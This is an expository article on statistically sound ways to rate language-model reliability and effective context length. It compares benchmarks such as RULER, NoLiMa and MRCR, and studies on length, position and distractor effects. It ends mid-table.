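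To see how often the shortcut fails, the researchers simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known success rates. At 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over success rates from 0 to 100%, and the intervals miss more often near the top, where a reliability rating would fall. A model with a true rate of 99% gets all 100 questions right about 37% of the time, and the shortcut then gives an interval of zero width at 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones, which are about as easy to compute.

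Better intervals still require independent questions. Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same document, and a model that misreads the document may get them all wrong. Suppose an evaluator asks 13 questions about each of 23 contracts and the model answers all 299 correctly. If the questions are independent, this supports 99% reliability. If the model always gets either all or none of a contract's questions right, the evaluator has only 23 independent results, which support 87.8%.

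Aircraft engineers have a similar problem, because something unusual may have affected any single production lot. The FAA's *Sample Size Considerations for Comparative Test and Analysis*, a draft circular on replacement engine parts, therefore suggests sampling at least ten parts from each of three or more lots.

Evaluators can account for related benchmark questions by calculating clustered standard errors. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for doing this, cites earlier work in which clustered standard errors were more than three times as large as the usual ones. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as cutting the number of independent questions to one-ninth. The paper also reanalyzes a public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighboring ranks were not statistically significant.

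Another approach is to resample whole clusters. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) drew 10,000 random resamples of its metrics, keeping all the conversations for each metric together. This accounts for the dependence between those conversations, but it can't make up for having few clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave accurate intervals at all the sample sizes.

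Repeated runs don't replace new questions. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with 37 questions, reports a standard error of 0.15 points from the choice of questions and 0.08 from variation between runs, which combine to 0.17. Even with unlimited runs, the 0.15 from the choice of questions would remain.

### Whether the questions represent real use

A bound applies only to the population the evaluator sampled. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact test questions, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider set of similar questions. In an analysis of 22 models, the error bars were wider for generalized accuracy, and some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

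Neither figure necessarily describes a particular user's work. Suppose a model succeeds on 99% of typed contracts and 80% of scanned ones. It will score about 98% on a benchmark with 5% scanned contracts, but will succeed only 89.5% of the time at a law firm where half the contracts are scans. More questions from the same benchmark would only make the 98% more precise. To estimate its own success rate, the firm needs to test the model on a random sample of its own contracts.

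Questions that appeared in a model's training data are also a poor sample, because the model may remember the answers. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) treats this contamination as a reason to doubt that a score reflects general ability. Keeping the questions secret helps. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a program announced in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see.

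### Wrong answer keys

Alejandro Vidal points out in a talk listed by AI Engineer (2026) that some benchmark answer keys contain errors, which a total score doesn't reveal. These errors hardly matter when models score 60%, but they can make a 99% rating impossible to earn. If 2% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a model that never makes a mistake has only about a 1 in 420 chance of a perfect score on 299 randomly chosen questions.

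Evaluators can use statistical models to look for faulty questions. NIST's method estimates the difficulty of each question from the results of many AI models, and an unexpected estimate can be a sign that the question is faulty.

Removing questions can bias the score, however. An evaluator who checks only the questions that the model failed will find the errors that hurt the model but not the ones that helped it, so the score can only rise. The FAA's draft circular has a stricter rule for unusual parts, requiring applicants to investigate the cause and forbidding them to drop an extreme part without proof that it failed to conform to the design.

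### Models that change after the test

A guaranteed strength depends on the manufacturing process staying the same. The FAA's *Use of Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS) Handbook*, a draft policy, defines a material's allowable strength as a value derived from "a stable process." Stability is a particular concern with 3D-printed metals, because two machines of the same model can produce metal of different strengths. Manufacturers who want to use published values for these metals have to show that their own process gives equivalent results, and may need to test again if they change a key part of it.

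After an evaluator tests a language model, its provider can change the model behind the product name or the software around it. The 299 successes are then evidence only about the old version. Rerunning 50 questions and finding no significant difference would not justify keeping the old rating, because a test that small would miss most differences that matter. The FAA's circular warns against inferring equivalence from such a result. Applicants who want to show that two parts are equivalent must first decide how large a difference is acceptable, and then collect enough evidence to rule out a larger one.

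The circular's formula for the number of specimens in each group is

N = 2s²(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where s is the standard deviation, d is the largest acceptable difference, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the permitted error rates. In the circular's own example, z₁ is 1.28 and z₂ is 1.64. With these values, an evaluator who wanted to show that a model with a 95% success rate had changed by no more than two percentage points would need about 2,000 independent trials of each version. Giving both versions the same questions can lower that number, because differences in difficulty between questions then largely cancel out.

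## How effective context length is measured

The trial counts in the previous section are for a single input length. To measure how much text a model can handle, an evaluator repeats the test at several lengths and finds the length at which the score drops below a chosen threshold. Running 299 trials at each of six lengths takes 1,794 requests. Researchers largely agree on how to run such a test but set the threshold differently, and choosing one reasonable threshold over another can reverse the ranking of two models.

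### A length test, step by step

The evaluator begins with a short task that has a known answer. For the lawyer's model, the task might be to read one contract, which lets a supplier called Harlow Metals raise prices without notice, and say which supplier may do this. The model should answer correctly when given only that contract, because otherwise a failure on a longer input might have nothing to do with length. The evaluator also asks the question without the contract, in case the model can guess or remember the answer. *100-LongBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) discards any question on which a model scores above a set level without being given the text.

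Next, the evaluator pads the input with other text, often doubling the length at each step from about 4,000 tokens (4K) to 128K, and asks the same question at each length. Yang and colleagues take one article that contains the answer, add random articles until the input is just under the target length, and shuffle the order. Several older benchmarks gave each question a text of fixed length, so their average scores mostly reflected whichever length was most common. In the lawyer's case, the added contracts must not let any other supplier raise prices without notice, or the question would have two right answers.

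*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) sets lengths in characters, from 10,000 to a million, because the same text yields different token counts in different models. A million characters of English is about 250,000 tokens, so readers can't compare these lengths directly with a context window, which is measured in tokens.

The evaluator also places the key passage at different positions, since a model may find it more easily in some than in others. For its simplest task, *Needle Threading* (2024) reports the shortest limit found at any position, which is the most cautious choice. Averaging over positions would give a longer limit, but a user rarely knows where in a document the important passage is.

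When scoring answers, a strict evaluator can require more than correctness. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* also requires the model to cite the passage that supports its answer, which helps catch lucky guesses.

Finally, the evaluator sets a passing score and reports the longest tested length at which the model passes, provided that it also passes at every shorter length tested.

Definitions of effective context length differ on the minimum acceptable performance. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the effective context window as the point where the quality of a model's reasoning becomes undesirably low. It gives no numerical threshold, so anyone who runs a test has to choose one.

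### A fixed bar

The simplest choice is to hold every model to the same score. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) did this with 17 models. Those models are now outdated, but researchers still use its tasks.

The 13 tasks fall into four groups. In the retrieval tasks, the model has to find a "needle" hidden in a "haystack" of unrelated text. The needle might be a sentence giving the "special magic number" for some word, which the model has to report. Harder versions hide several numbers and ask for one or all of them. In the tracing task, the text states that X1 equals 12345 and, much later, that X2 equals X1. The model has to list every variable equal to 12345. The aggregation tasks ask for the most common words in a long list. The last group uses ordinary reading-comprehension questions, with the relevant paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones.

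For each task, Hsieh and colleagues generated 500 examples at each of six lengths from 4K to 128K, which makes 6,500 examples per length. They set the bar at 85.6%, the average score of a small 2023 model, Llama2-7B, at 4K, the longest input it was built for. A model's effective length is the longest at which its own average over the 13 tasks is above that. These are some of the results:

| Model | Claimed length | Effective length | Score at 4K | Score at 32K | Score at 128K |
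|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | over 128K | 96.7% | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 64K | 96.6% | 93.2% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 128K | 64K | 96.5% | 94.8% | 66.6% |
| GradientAI Llama 3 (70B) | 1M | 16K | 95.1% | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| LWM (7B) | 1M | under 4K | 82.3% | 69.1% | 65.0% |

All 17 models had a claimed context length of at least 32K tokens, but only ten met the threshold at that length. Nearly all 17 had almost perfect scores on the plain single-needle test, which developers often used at the time to show that a long context window worked.

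The main problem with the 85.6% threshold is that it is unrelated to any user's needs. Raising it to 95% would reduce GPT-4's effective length from 64K to 16K tokens, and that of Qwen2 (72B) from 32K to 8K.

The cut-off also draws finer distinctions than the data support. GradientAI's model scored 85.4% at 32K, 0.2 points below the cut-off, so its effective length is rated at 16K. The standard error would be about 0.4 points even if all 6,500 examples were independent, so a slightly luckier sample would have doubled the rating to 32K.

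Averaging over tasks can also hide failures on individual tasks. A model could score 100% on eleven tasks and 6.4% on the other two and still average 85.6%. Someone whose work resembled one of those two would find the model useless at a length it had officially passed. The scoring is also lenient, because it counts only how many of the right answers appear in the output. The lawyer's model could list every relevant clause along with a dozen irrelevant ones and still get full marks.

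Effective length also depends on how hard evaluators choose to make these tasks. Hsieh and colleagues chose settings at which most models did well at 4K. When they gave one model, Yi-34B, eight items to look up in a long text instead of one, its score dropped by about 15 points. They acknowledge that they do not report results by position and could not confirm that their benchmark's artificial tasks predict performance on real documents. They recommend it as a quick check and prefer more realistic tests where these exist.

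A fixed threshold does not measure how much a model's score drops as the input grows. LWM lost about 17 points between 4K and 128K tokens, while Llama 3.1 (70B) lost 30. Yet LWM has no effective length, because it already scored below the threshold at 4K.

### A bar relative to the model's own score

An evaluator can measure how well a model handles long inputs by comparing its score on them with its score on short ones. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for effective context length at 85% of each model's short-input score.

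Their test also hides a fact in a long text, but the question shares few words with that fact. For instance, the text might say that Mara lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask which character has been to Paris, so a model can't find the answer by looking for "Paris". The researchers ran 7,540 tests at each length up to 32K. The base score comes from inputs of 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens.

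GPT-4o, for example, had a base score of 99.3%, so its threshold was 84.4%. It scored 81.6% at 16K tokens, below the threshold, so its effective length was 8K, one-sixteenth of its context window. The project's results page, *NoLiMa* (2025), added newer models in June 2025. GPT-4.1 had an effective length of 16K tokens against a claimed 1 million, and Llama 4 Scout had 1K against a claimed 10 million.

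These lengths are much shorter than the RULER ones, partly because the task is harder. A result of "64K" on one test and "8K" on the other is therefore not evidence of a change in how well models handle length.

A relative bar is easier to clear for a model that has a low base score. GPT-4o mini had a base score of 84.9% and a bar of 72.2%, while Llama 3.1 (8B) had a base score of 76.7% and a bar of 65.2%. At 2K, GPT-4o mini was more accurate, with 58.2% against 54.4%. But its effective length is shorter, under 1K compared with 1K for Llama 3.1 (8B), because its bar was higher.

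Any single cut-off, fixed or relative, also hides how a model performs beyond it. On the same test, Llama 3.1 (405B) has an effective length of 2K, while Jamba 1.5 Mini's is below 1K. But Jamba declines more slowly, so it scores higher than the much larger Llama model from 8K onward and leads by 43.6% to 38.0% at 32K. Both scores are too low for most uses, but someone choosing between the two for 32K inputs by effective length would pick the worse model.

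The researchers placed each fact at 26 positions, so the 7,540 tests come from 290 combinations of question and surrounding text. Results within a combination are probably related, so the tests provide less evidence than 7,540 independent ones would. This matters for a model like Command R+, which scored 77.0% at 1K, 0.3 points below its threshold.

Yang and colleagues use a relative measure as well, but without a bar. They call it LongScore and define it at length l as

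LongScore = (S_l − B) / B

where S_l is the model's score at that length and B is its base ability, the average of its scores at 2K, 4K and 6K. A model that scores 80% on short inputs and 60% at 64K has a LongScore of (60 − 80) / 80, or −25%. NoLiMa's bar of 85% corresponds to a LongScore of −15%, although the two projects measure the base at different lengths.

One study aimed to separate skill at a task from the ability to keep using that skill in a long text. It tested models on eight tasks, including question answering and summarization, with 100 samples per task at each length. Qwen2.5-14B had the best average score from 8K to 128K tokens, at 40.7%, while Llama 3.1 (8B) scored 36.3%. But Qwen lost more of its ability as the inputs grew, with an average LongScore, which measures this change, of −31.1% compared with −17.4% for Llama.

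When Yang and colleagues recalculated four of the RULER results, using the 4K score as the base, Yi-34B overtook Llama 3.1 (70B). The two were fairly close up to 64K. At 128K, Yi's score was 17% below its base and Llama's was 31% below.

The average LongScore combines results across context lengths, so it can hide the length at which a model fails. In one experiment, researchers extended a model's context window with a technique called position interpolation. The model scored 8–14% below its base at four of the five longer lengths, but at the longest its score fell from a base of 19.18 to 0.44. The average LongScore was −27.7%, which does not match the result at any of the five lengths.

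LongScore is also unstable if the model is poor at the task even on short inputs, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time on short inputs. With 100 samples at a longer length, the standard error is 4 points, which is a fifth of the short-input score. For a model that succeeds 95% of the time, it is about 2 points, or roughly 2% of the short-input score.

### The first measurable decline

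*Context Is What You Need* (Paulsen, 2025) defines a model's "maximum effective context window" as the largest number of tokens it can be given, for a particular type of problem, before its performance gets measurably worse.

Paulsen built the inputs from 10,000 invented people, each with some colored objects, in sentences such as "Abigail Holmes has 19 red balloons." Paulsen put four types of question to 11 models, gradually adding sentences, and collected more than 66,000 results. The simplest question is how many objects one person has. Two others are about totals, either of objects of one color or kind or of all objects. For the most complex, the model must find everyone with, say, red objects, sort the people by name, and join their numbers into one long string.

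Using the same data for every question shows that the limit depends on the task. OpenAI's o4-mini was among the best models at adding up one color but among the worst at looking up one person. GPT-5 made no mistakes on inputs below 500 tokens in the study's data. Paulsen points out that for color totals on inputs of up to 500 tokens, a developer could have replaced o4-mini with the much cheaper DeepSeek R1 without losing accuracy.

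According to Paulsen, some leading models failed with as few as 100 tokens, most had become much less accurate by 1,000, and all fell short of their advertised context windows, by as much as 99%. But in three of the four question types, a longer input also means more work. Each sentence is roughly ten tokens long, so a 1,000-token input describes about 100 people, and the model has to add 100 numbers to get the grand total. The added arithmetic could cause errors even if length itself did not. Paulsen argues that length is the cause, noting that models did better at totals for one color than at the grand total, even though the color total requires an extra step. However, the color total also involves far fewer additions, which would explain the result equally well. Only the question about one person requires no extra arithmetic as the input grows, and models did best on it.

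The definition also has a statistical flaw, because whether a decline is measurable depends on how many trials the evaluator runs. More trials reveal smaller declines, so the effective window shrinks as the evidence improves. By contrast, in the tests of material strength described earlier, more specimens allowed engineers to claim a higher strength. Paulsen reports extremely small p-values, which are strong evidence that accuracy changes with length but don't identify a length at which the model stops being good enough.

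### How the choice of bar changes the ranking

The scores below are for two invented models on the same task.

| Input length | Model A | Model B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4K | 98% | 88% |
| 8K | 96% | 87% |
| 16K | 92% | 84% |
| 32K | 86% | 82% |
| 64K | 80% | 79% |
| 128K | 70% | 76% |

With a fixed threshold of 85%, Model A passes up to 32K and Model B only up to 8K. If the threshold is instead 85% of each model's own score at 4K, Model A needs 83.3% and still passes only up to 32K, while Model B needs 74.8% and scores at least that at every length in the table. Model A's effective length is therefore four times Model B's under the fixed threshold, but a quarter of Model B's under the relative one.

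The other two approaches also favor Model B. For "measurable decline", a drop from the 4K score counts in the next table if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, the usual test at the 5% level.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed bar of 85% | 32K | 8K |
| 85% of the model's own 4K score | 32K | 128K |
| Last length before a measurable decline, 500 trials per length | 8K | 16K |
| Last length before a measurable decline, 5,000 trials per length | 4K | 8K |
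| Average LongScore, 8K to 128K | −13.5% | −7.3% |

Running ten times as many trials halves both models' limits under the "measurable decline" rule, though neither model has changed.

The choice of bar can also reverse the order of real models. On NoLiMa, Llama 3.3 (70B) scored 81.5% at 4K, so a fixed bar of 80% would give it an effective length of 4K, compared with 2K for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Modarressi and colleagues report the opposite order, 2K for Llama and 4K for Claude, because each model's bar depends on its base score. Llama's higher base score gave it a bar of 82.7%, while Claude's was 74.4%.

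Relative measures suit researchers testing a new way to extend the context window, because they want to know how much performance the extension preserves. But if the lawyer needs 85% accuracy, Model B is unsuitable for a 32K input, however little its accuracy drops from shorter inputs. A rating should therefore use a fixed accuracy threshold, based on the consequences of a mistake, and include the scores at each length. Readers can then apply a different threshold. For example, if 76% is enough, Model B is the better choice at 128K.

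### Recent scores at up to a million tokens

Developers now test at lengths far beyond 128K. One test, multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR), gives the model a long conversation containing several nearly identical requests, for example eight requests for a poem about rivers, each answered with a different poem. The model must then reproduce a specific one, such as the third, so it has to keep track of the order as well as find the right kind of text.

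OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of that model, gives these scores for the eight-needle version:

| Input length | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| 256K–512K | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512K–1M | 73.8% | 96.3% |

Between one model and the next, the shortfall from a perfect score in the longer range fell about sevenfold, from 26.2 points to 3.7. In 2024, GPT-4 scored below 85.6% at 128K on the RULER tasks. The tests differ, so comparing their scores gives only a rough measure of progress, but retrieving a passage from a very long input is no longer an obvious weakness.

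These percentages are not yet reliability levels. The MRCR grader measures how closely a reply matches the correct text and gives partial credit for partial matches, so the share of perfect replies in the longer range is at most 96.3%. Each figure also covers a wide range of lengths, so performance at a full million tokens could be worse than the average for 512K–1M. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does, so a customer using the default may get worse results.

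OpenAI's table leaves the Claude and Gemini columns blank for this test. Anthropic has used a different one, GraphWalks, in which the input is a long list of links between the points of a network. In the "parents" task, the model names every point that links directly to a given one. The "BFS" task (for breadth-first search) requires it to follow links outward from a starting point and name the points a set number of steps away. Agentpedia, a website for developers, reports these results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5:

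| Task and input length | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| BFS, 256K | 85.9 | 91.1 |
| BFS, 1M | 68.1 | 79.4 |
| Parents, 1M | 83.3 | 97.5 |

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. At a million tokens, the direct lookup task is close to solved, but the multi-step task is not. Mythos 5's BFS score also falls by nearly 12 points between 256K and 1M tokens, so its performance on this task still depends on context length.

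A score of 79.4 fails a fixed threshold of 85.6, but it would pass a threshold set at 85% of the model's short-input score if that short-input score were 93.4 or lower.

GraphWalks scores are also averages with partial credit. Each answer is scored by F1, which combines the share of the model's listed points that are correct with the share of all correct points that it listed. If ten points are correct and the model lists eight of them plus two wrong ones, both shares, and therefore F1, are 80%. One model could average about 80% by making small mistakes in every answer, and another by getting four answers in five exactly right and the rest completely wrong. The lawyer needs every relevant clause and no others, a standard the first model never meets and the second meets 80% of the time.

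Anthropic has since changed its choice of test. The long-context section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published about six weeks after the Mythos 5 card, covers only ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. It is hard to follow progress on a single task from model to model using such documents.

*NoLiMa* asks questions that share no wording with the answer, which makes it a tougher test than either lookup task. In the June 2025 results, GPT-4.1 dropped from a base score of 97.0% to 64.7% at 128K tokens. Reasoning before answering helped some models but didn't remove the decline. On a harder set of ten question-and-fact pairs, OpenAI's o1 fell from 99.9% to 31.1% at 32K, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.1% to 58.6%. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to the largest current ones.

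Small models that people can run on their own machines still have the problem. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (November 2026) includes results for the unmodified Qwen3-4B. On a RULER task that asks for several hidden values, the model scored 93.8% at 4K and 99.6% at 64K, and stayed above 92% in between. By that test, its effective length is at least 64K, whether the threshold is a fixed score of 85.6% or 85% of the model's own score at 4K. On NoLiMa, however, it scored 30.6% at 4K and 4.0% at 32K.

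## Why usable context depends on more than length

Qwen3-4B did far worse on NoLiMa than on the RULER task with inputs of the same length, so something other than length made NoLiMa harder. Researchers have studied four stress variables that can make a model fail even when the input fits in its context window: the length of the input, the position of the passage the model needs, competing text (text that resembles or contradicts that passage), and the amount of reasoning the question takes.

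In ordinary use, these factors tend to increase together. Each contract the lawyer adds lengthens the input and also brings in more clauses about prices and more definitions to keep apart. To find out which change hurts performance, researchers have to vary one factor and hold the others constant.

### How a model divides its attention

Most language models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. Before writing each token, the model gives every earlier token a score for how relevant it seems, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. The conversion, called softmax, gives the evidence (the text that contains the answer) a share of

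a = exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

where s is the evidence's score and the sum covers the scores sⱼ of all the other tokens.

Suppose the evidence is a single token with an attention score of 12 and each unrelated token scores 0. Since exp(12) is about 163,000 and exp(0) is 1, the evidence gets 84% of the attention among 32,000 unrelated tokens. A near-copy of the evidence that also scores 12 gets as much attention as about 163,000 unrelated tokens. With no other text, one near-copy cuts the evidence's share to 50%, and five cut it to 17%.

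Even unrelated text reduces the share of attention on the evidence, an effect known as attention dilution. In this example, a million unrelated tokens would leave the evidence with 14% of the attention. A model can offset this by scoring the evidence higher, and each doubling of the input requires raising the score by only about 0.7. Real models run many such calculations in parallel with different scores, so the example shows only the direction of the effects.

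*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) presents a theory of this competition in which the number of strong competitors matters as well as the number of tokens. Its experiment kept the input at 300 records, about 20,000 tokens, and changed how closely the other records resembled the right one. In the hardest version, the other records described people with the same surname. The results fit the theory, but the experiment did not measure attention directly.

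### Does length alone lower accuracy?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, argued that a long input lowers a model's performance even when it can easily find the evidence. They inserted filler into short problems, between the facts at the start and the question at the end. With 30,000 tokens in the input, Llama 3.1 (8B) could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%.

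The filler in that test was a set of essays, which might have distracted the model. Du and colleagues therefore replaced the essays with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. Finally, they masked the filler, which means they blocked the model's attention from reaching it. The model could then see only the facts and the question, as in the short version, but the position numbers still counted the hidden tokens. These are the scores with no filler and with 30,000 hidden tokens:

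| Task | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Mistral (7B) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% |

With no filler left to distract the model, Du and colleagues concluded that length alone hurts.

Liu (2026) disputes this in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Each input contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for the river's code. Liu surrounded the sentence with visible unrelated text, the same text masked, or more sentences about secret codes, while keeping the input's length and the sentence's position fixed. The study covers 126,473 trials on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

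At 32K tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code at least 96% of the time when the unrelated text around it was visible. When Liu masked that text, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%. The input was equally long in both cases, so length alone cannot explain the drop. Liu attributes it to the gap of thousands of empty positions that masking leaves, which did not occur in the model's training. If Liu is right, Du and colleagues measured the effect of an unfamiliar input rather than a long one.

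Blank spaces turn out to be a strange input too. Liu gave Qwen2.5-1.5B multiple-choice questions from MMLU with about 4,000 tokens of each filler:

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible unrelated text | 57.5% |
| Masked text | 53.9% |
| Blank spaces | 36.0% |

This removes much, but not all, of the support for a pure length effect. Mistral's score on school mathematics fell from 70.6% to 35.5% with 26,250 tokens of essays, which are normal text. Liu's main task only requires looking up a code, and Liu did not test visible filler on MMLU beyond about 4,000 tokens. Liu accepts that length may still hurt reasoning.

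### The contradictions in Liu's test

When Liu filled the input with other sentences about secret codes, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21% at 8K to 32K tokens. Liu attributes the drop to competition for attention. Across the five models, the evidence's share of attention explained 35–58% of the variation in loss, while length explained at most 8%. Loss here measures how far the probability of the right code fell. Liu did not test whether changing the attention changed accuracy, so the link between them is a correlation.

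The competing sentences also make the test question ambiguous. Liu drew their subjects at random from 51 nouns, so some give the river a second code, and nothing in the text shows which code is right. With one such contradiction, even a perfect reader would be right only half the time. The average 32K-token input had about 50 contradictions, and the model did better than the roughly 2% expected from choosing blindly among the codes.

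The five models scored 97–100% on inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens that happened to contain no contradiction, even though the filler had the same format as the evidence. Contradictions hurt performance more than the ambiguity alone explains. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single contradiction cut the probability of the right code to about a quarter, while an even split would have halved it. But every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one contradiction, so the experiment cannot show how the models would handle competing text that a careful reader could tell apart.

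It is also a single artificial task. No model in the study had more than 3 billion parameters, except for a 7-billion-parameter model in the repeat of the masking test. Outsiders cannot repeat the attention measurements on closed models such as GPT or Claude.

### Unrelated text in larger models

The accuracy results are easier to check on larger models, and they mostly support Liu's claim that unrelated text does little to reduce accuracy. In one experiment in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, models had to combine two facts hidden among thousands of dissimilar ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% correctly at every length up to a million characters, or about 250,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed between 93% and 100% up to 700,000 characters.

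*GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning about networks at lengths of up to 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at all three lengths tested, so something other than length made the task hard for it. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% at 200,000 tokens to 60% at 922,000. That drop was not statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a real 11-point decline, which would matter to users. Changing the type of unrelated filler, for example from essays to code, had no clear effect on either model.

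Du and colleagues also tested blank spaces on three commercial models that are now outdated. Most losses were much smaller than in the open models. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and Gemini 2.0 gained 6. A Claude model lost 68 points on multiple choice, but the same table lists identical figures for it on two unrelated tasks, so at least one of its rows is probably wrong.

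### Competing text with one right answer

A test with competing text is fair if the question still has only one right answer. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) used such text to test 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one test, models had to find the best writing advice from a college classmate, which was to write every week. The competing sentences gave a college professor's advice, the classmate's worst advice, or a high-school classmate's advice.

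Adding one competing sentence to the input lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Accuracy also fell faster with length when the question and the evidence were worded less alike. Chroma, which ran the tests, makes retrieval software and so benefits if customers doubt that models handle long inputs well, but it has published its code.

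Chroma also found that all 18 models located the evidence more easily when the sentences around it were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. Both versions contained the same sentences, so length and similarity cannot explain the difference. Chroma has no explanation for the result, which does not fit a simple account of competition.

*MUDDLE* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. It gave GPT-5 mini extra documents of the same length, either on the same topic as the source or chosen at random. Documents on the same topic lowered accuracy more, while random ones left it close to the score with no extra documents. The effect was small and varied between models.

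What a model learned in training can also interfere with its use of the text. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* includes questions whose evidence contradicts general knowledge. GLM-5.2 scored 72% on these questions, compared with 79% on similar questions without a contradiction. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 28% to 8%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed accurate.

The strongest models can now handle a lot of competing text, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on MRCR show. That is encouraging for the lawyer, whose contracts are full of it. One supplier may raise prices "on 30 days' notice", another "without notice" and a third "without notice, except as set out in Schedule 4". However, MRCR tests whether a model can find one item, and the lawyer needs every price-rise clause.

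Removing competing text before the model answers can improve accuracy. In *UNREAL*, Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026) had a small open model rank the passages of a long input and then answer from only the best ones. This raised accuracy on NoLiMa at 128K tokens from 1.0% to 24.8%. Keeping more passages improved accuracy at first, because the evidence was more likely to be among them, but then reduced it as competing text returned.

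Selection can also discard information the model needs. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) warns that tests of shortened inputs often fail to separate the two effects. The loss can be large if an answer depends on several passages. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, a search that returned ten passages found at least one of the required facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%.

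### Where the evidence stands

Older models answered best when the evidence was at the start or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle". *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives this pattern from the structure of transformers, the usual design for language models. According to the paper, the pattern is unavoidable in deep models, exists before training, and is stronger after the first 100 training steps.

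Full training seems to remove most position bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the document containing the answer at five different positions among 20 documents. On English questions, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions at each position, gaps of two or three points could be chance. DeepSeek-V4's gap was 6.2 points in Arabic, so English results may not hold for other languages. Chroma tried 11 positions in its simplest test and found no notable differences.

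The position of evidence in the input matters more when the surrounding text competes with it. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of the input and varied the filler. At 64K tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end. It solved about as many placed in the middle when the filler was news and encyclopedia text, but only 8% when the filler was other problems with worked solutions. Across the five models in the first round of tests, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems.

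Three of four newer models almost eliminated this weakness, scoring within 6 points of their end-position result. All four still struggled when the filler consisted of unanswered problems, even at 8K tokens:

| Model | Problem at the end | In the middle | In both places |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 96% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98% | 78% | 98% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 44% | 100% |

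Each figure comes from 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. The drops in the middle are too large to be chance, but they may occur because an input full of unanswered problems can make it unclear which one the model should solve. Repeating the target problem at the end removes that ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of this ambiguity from the effect of position.

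The layout of the input also matters. *Mixing Matters* (2026) gave the same ten documents to models with different internal designs and found that their accuracy varied with position in different ways. Changing the prompt's layout could alter this pattern as much as switching to another model family. A rating based on one position and one layout may therefore not hold for others.

### Questions that take several steps

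A long input should do more harm if the model has to find and combine several facts, because the model can make a mistake at each step. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) compared 200 SQuAD questions, which can each be answered from a single passage, with 200 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one. Dhara and Sheth kept a passage of up to 256 tokens containing the answer and added passages from other questions in the same set.

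| Model and questions | 256 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1, SQuAD | 63.5% | 57.0% |
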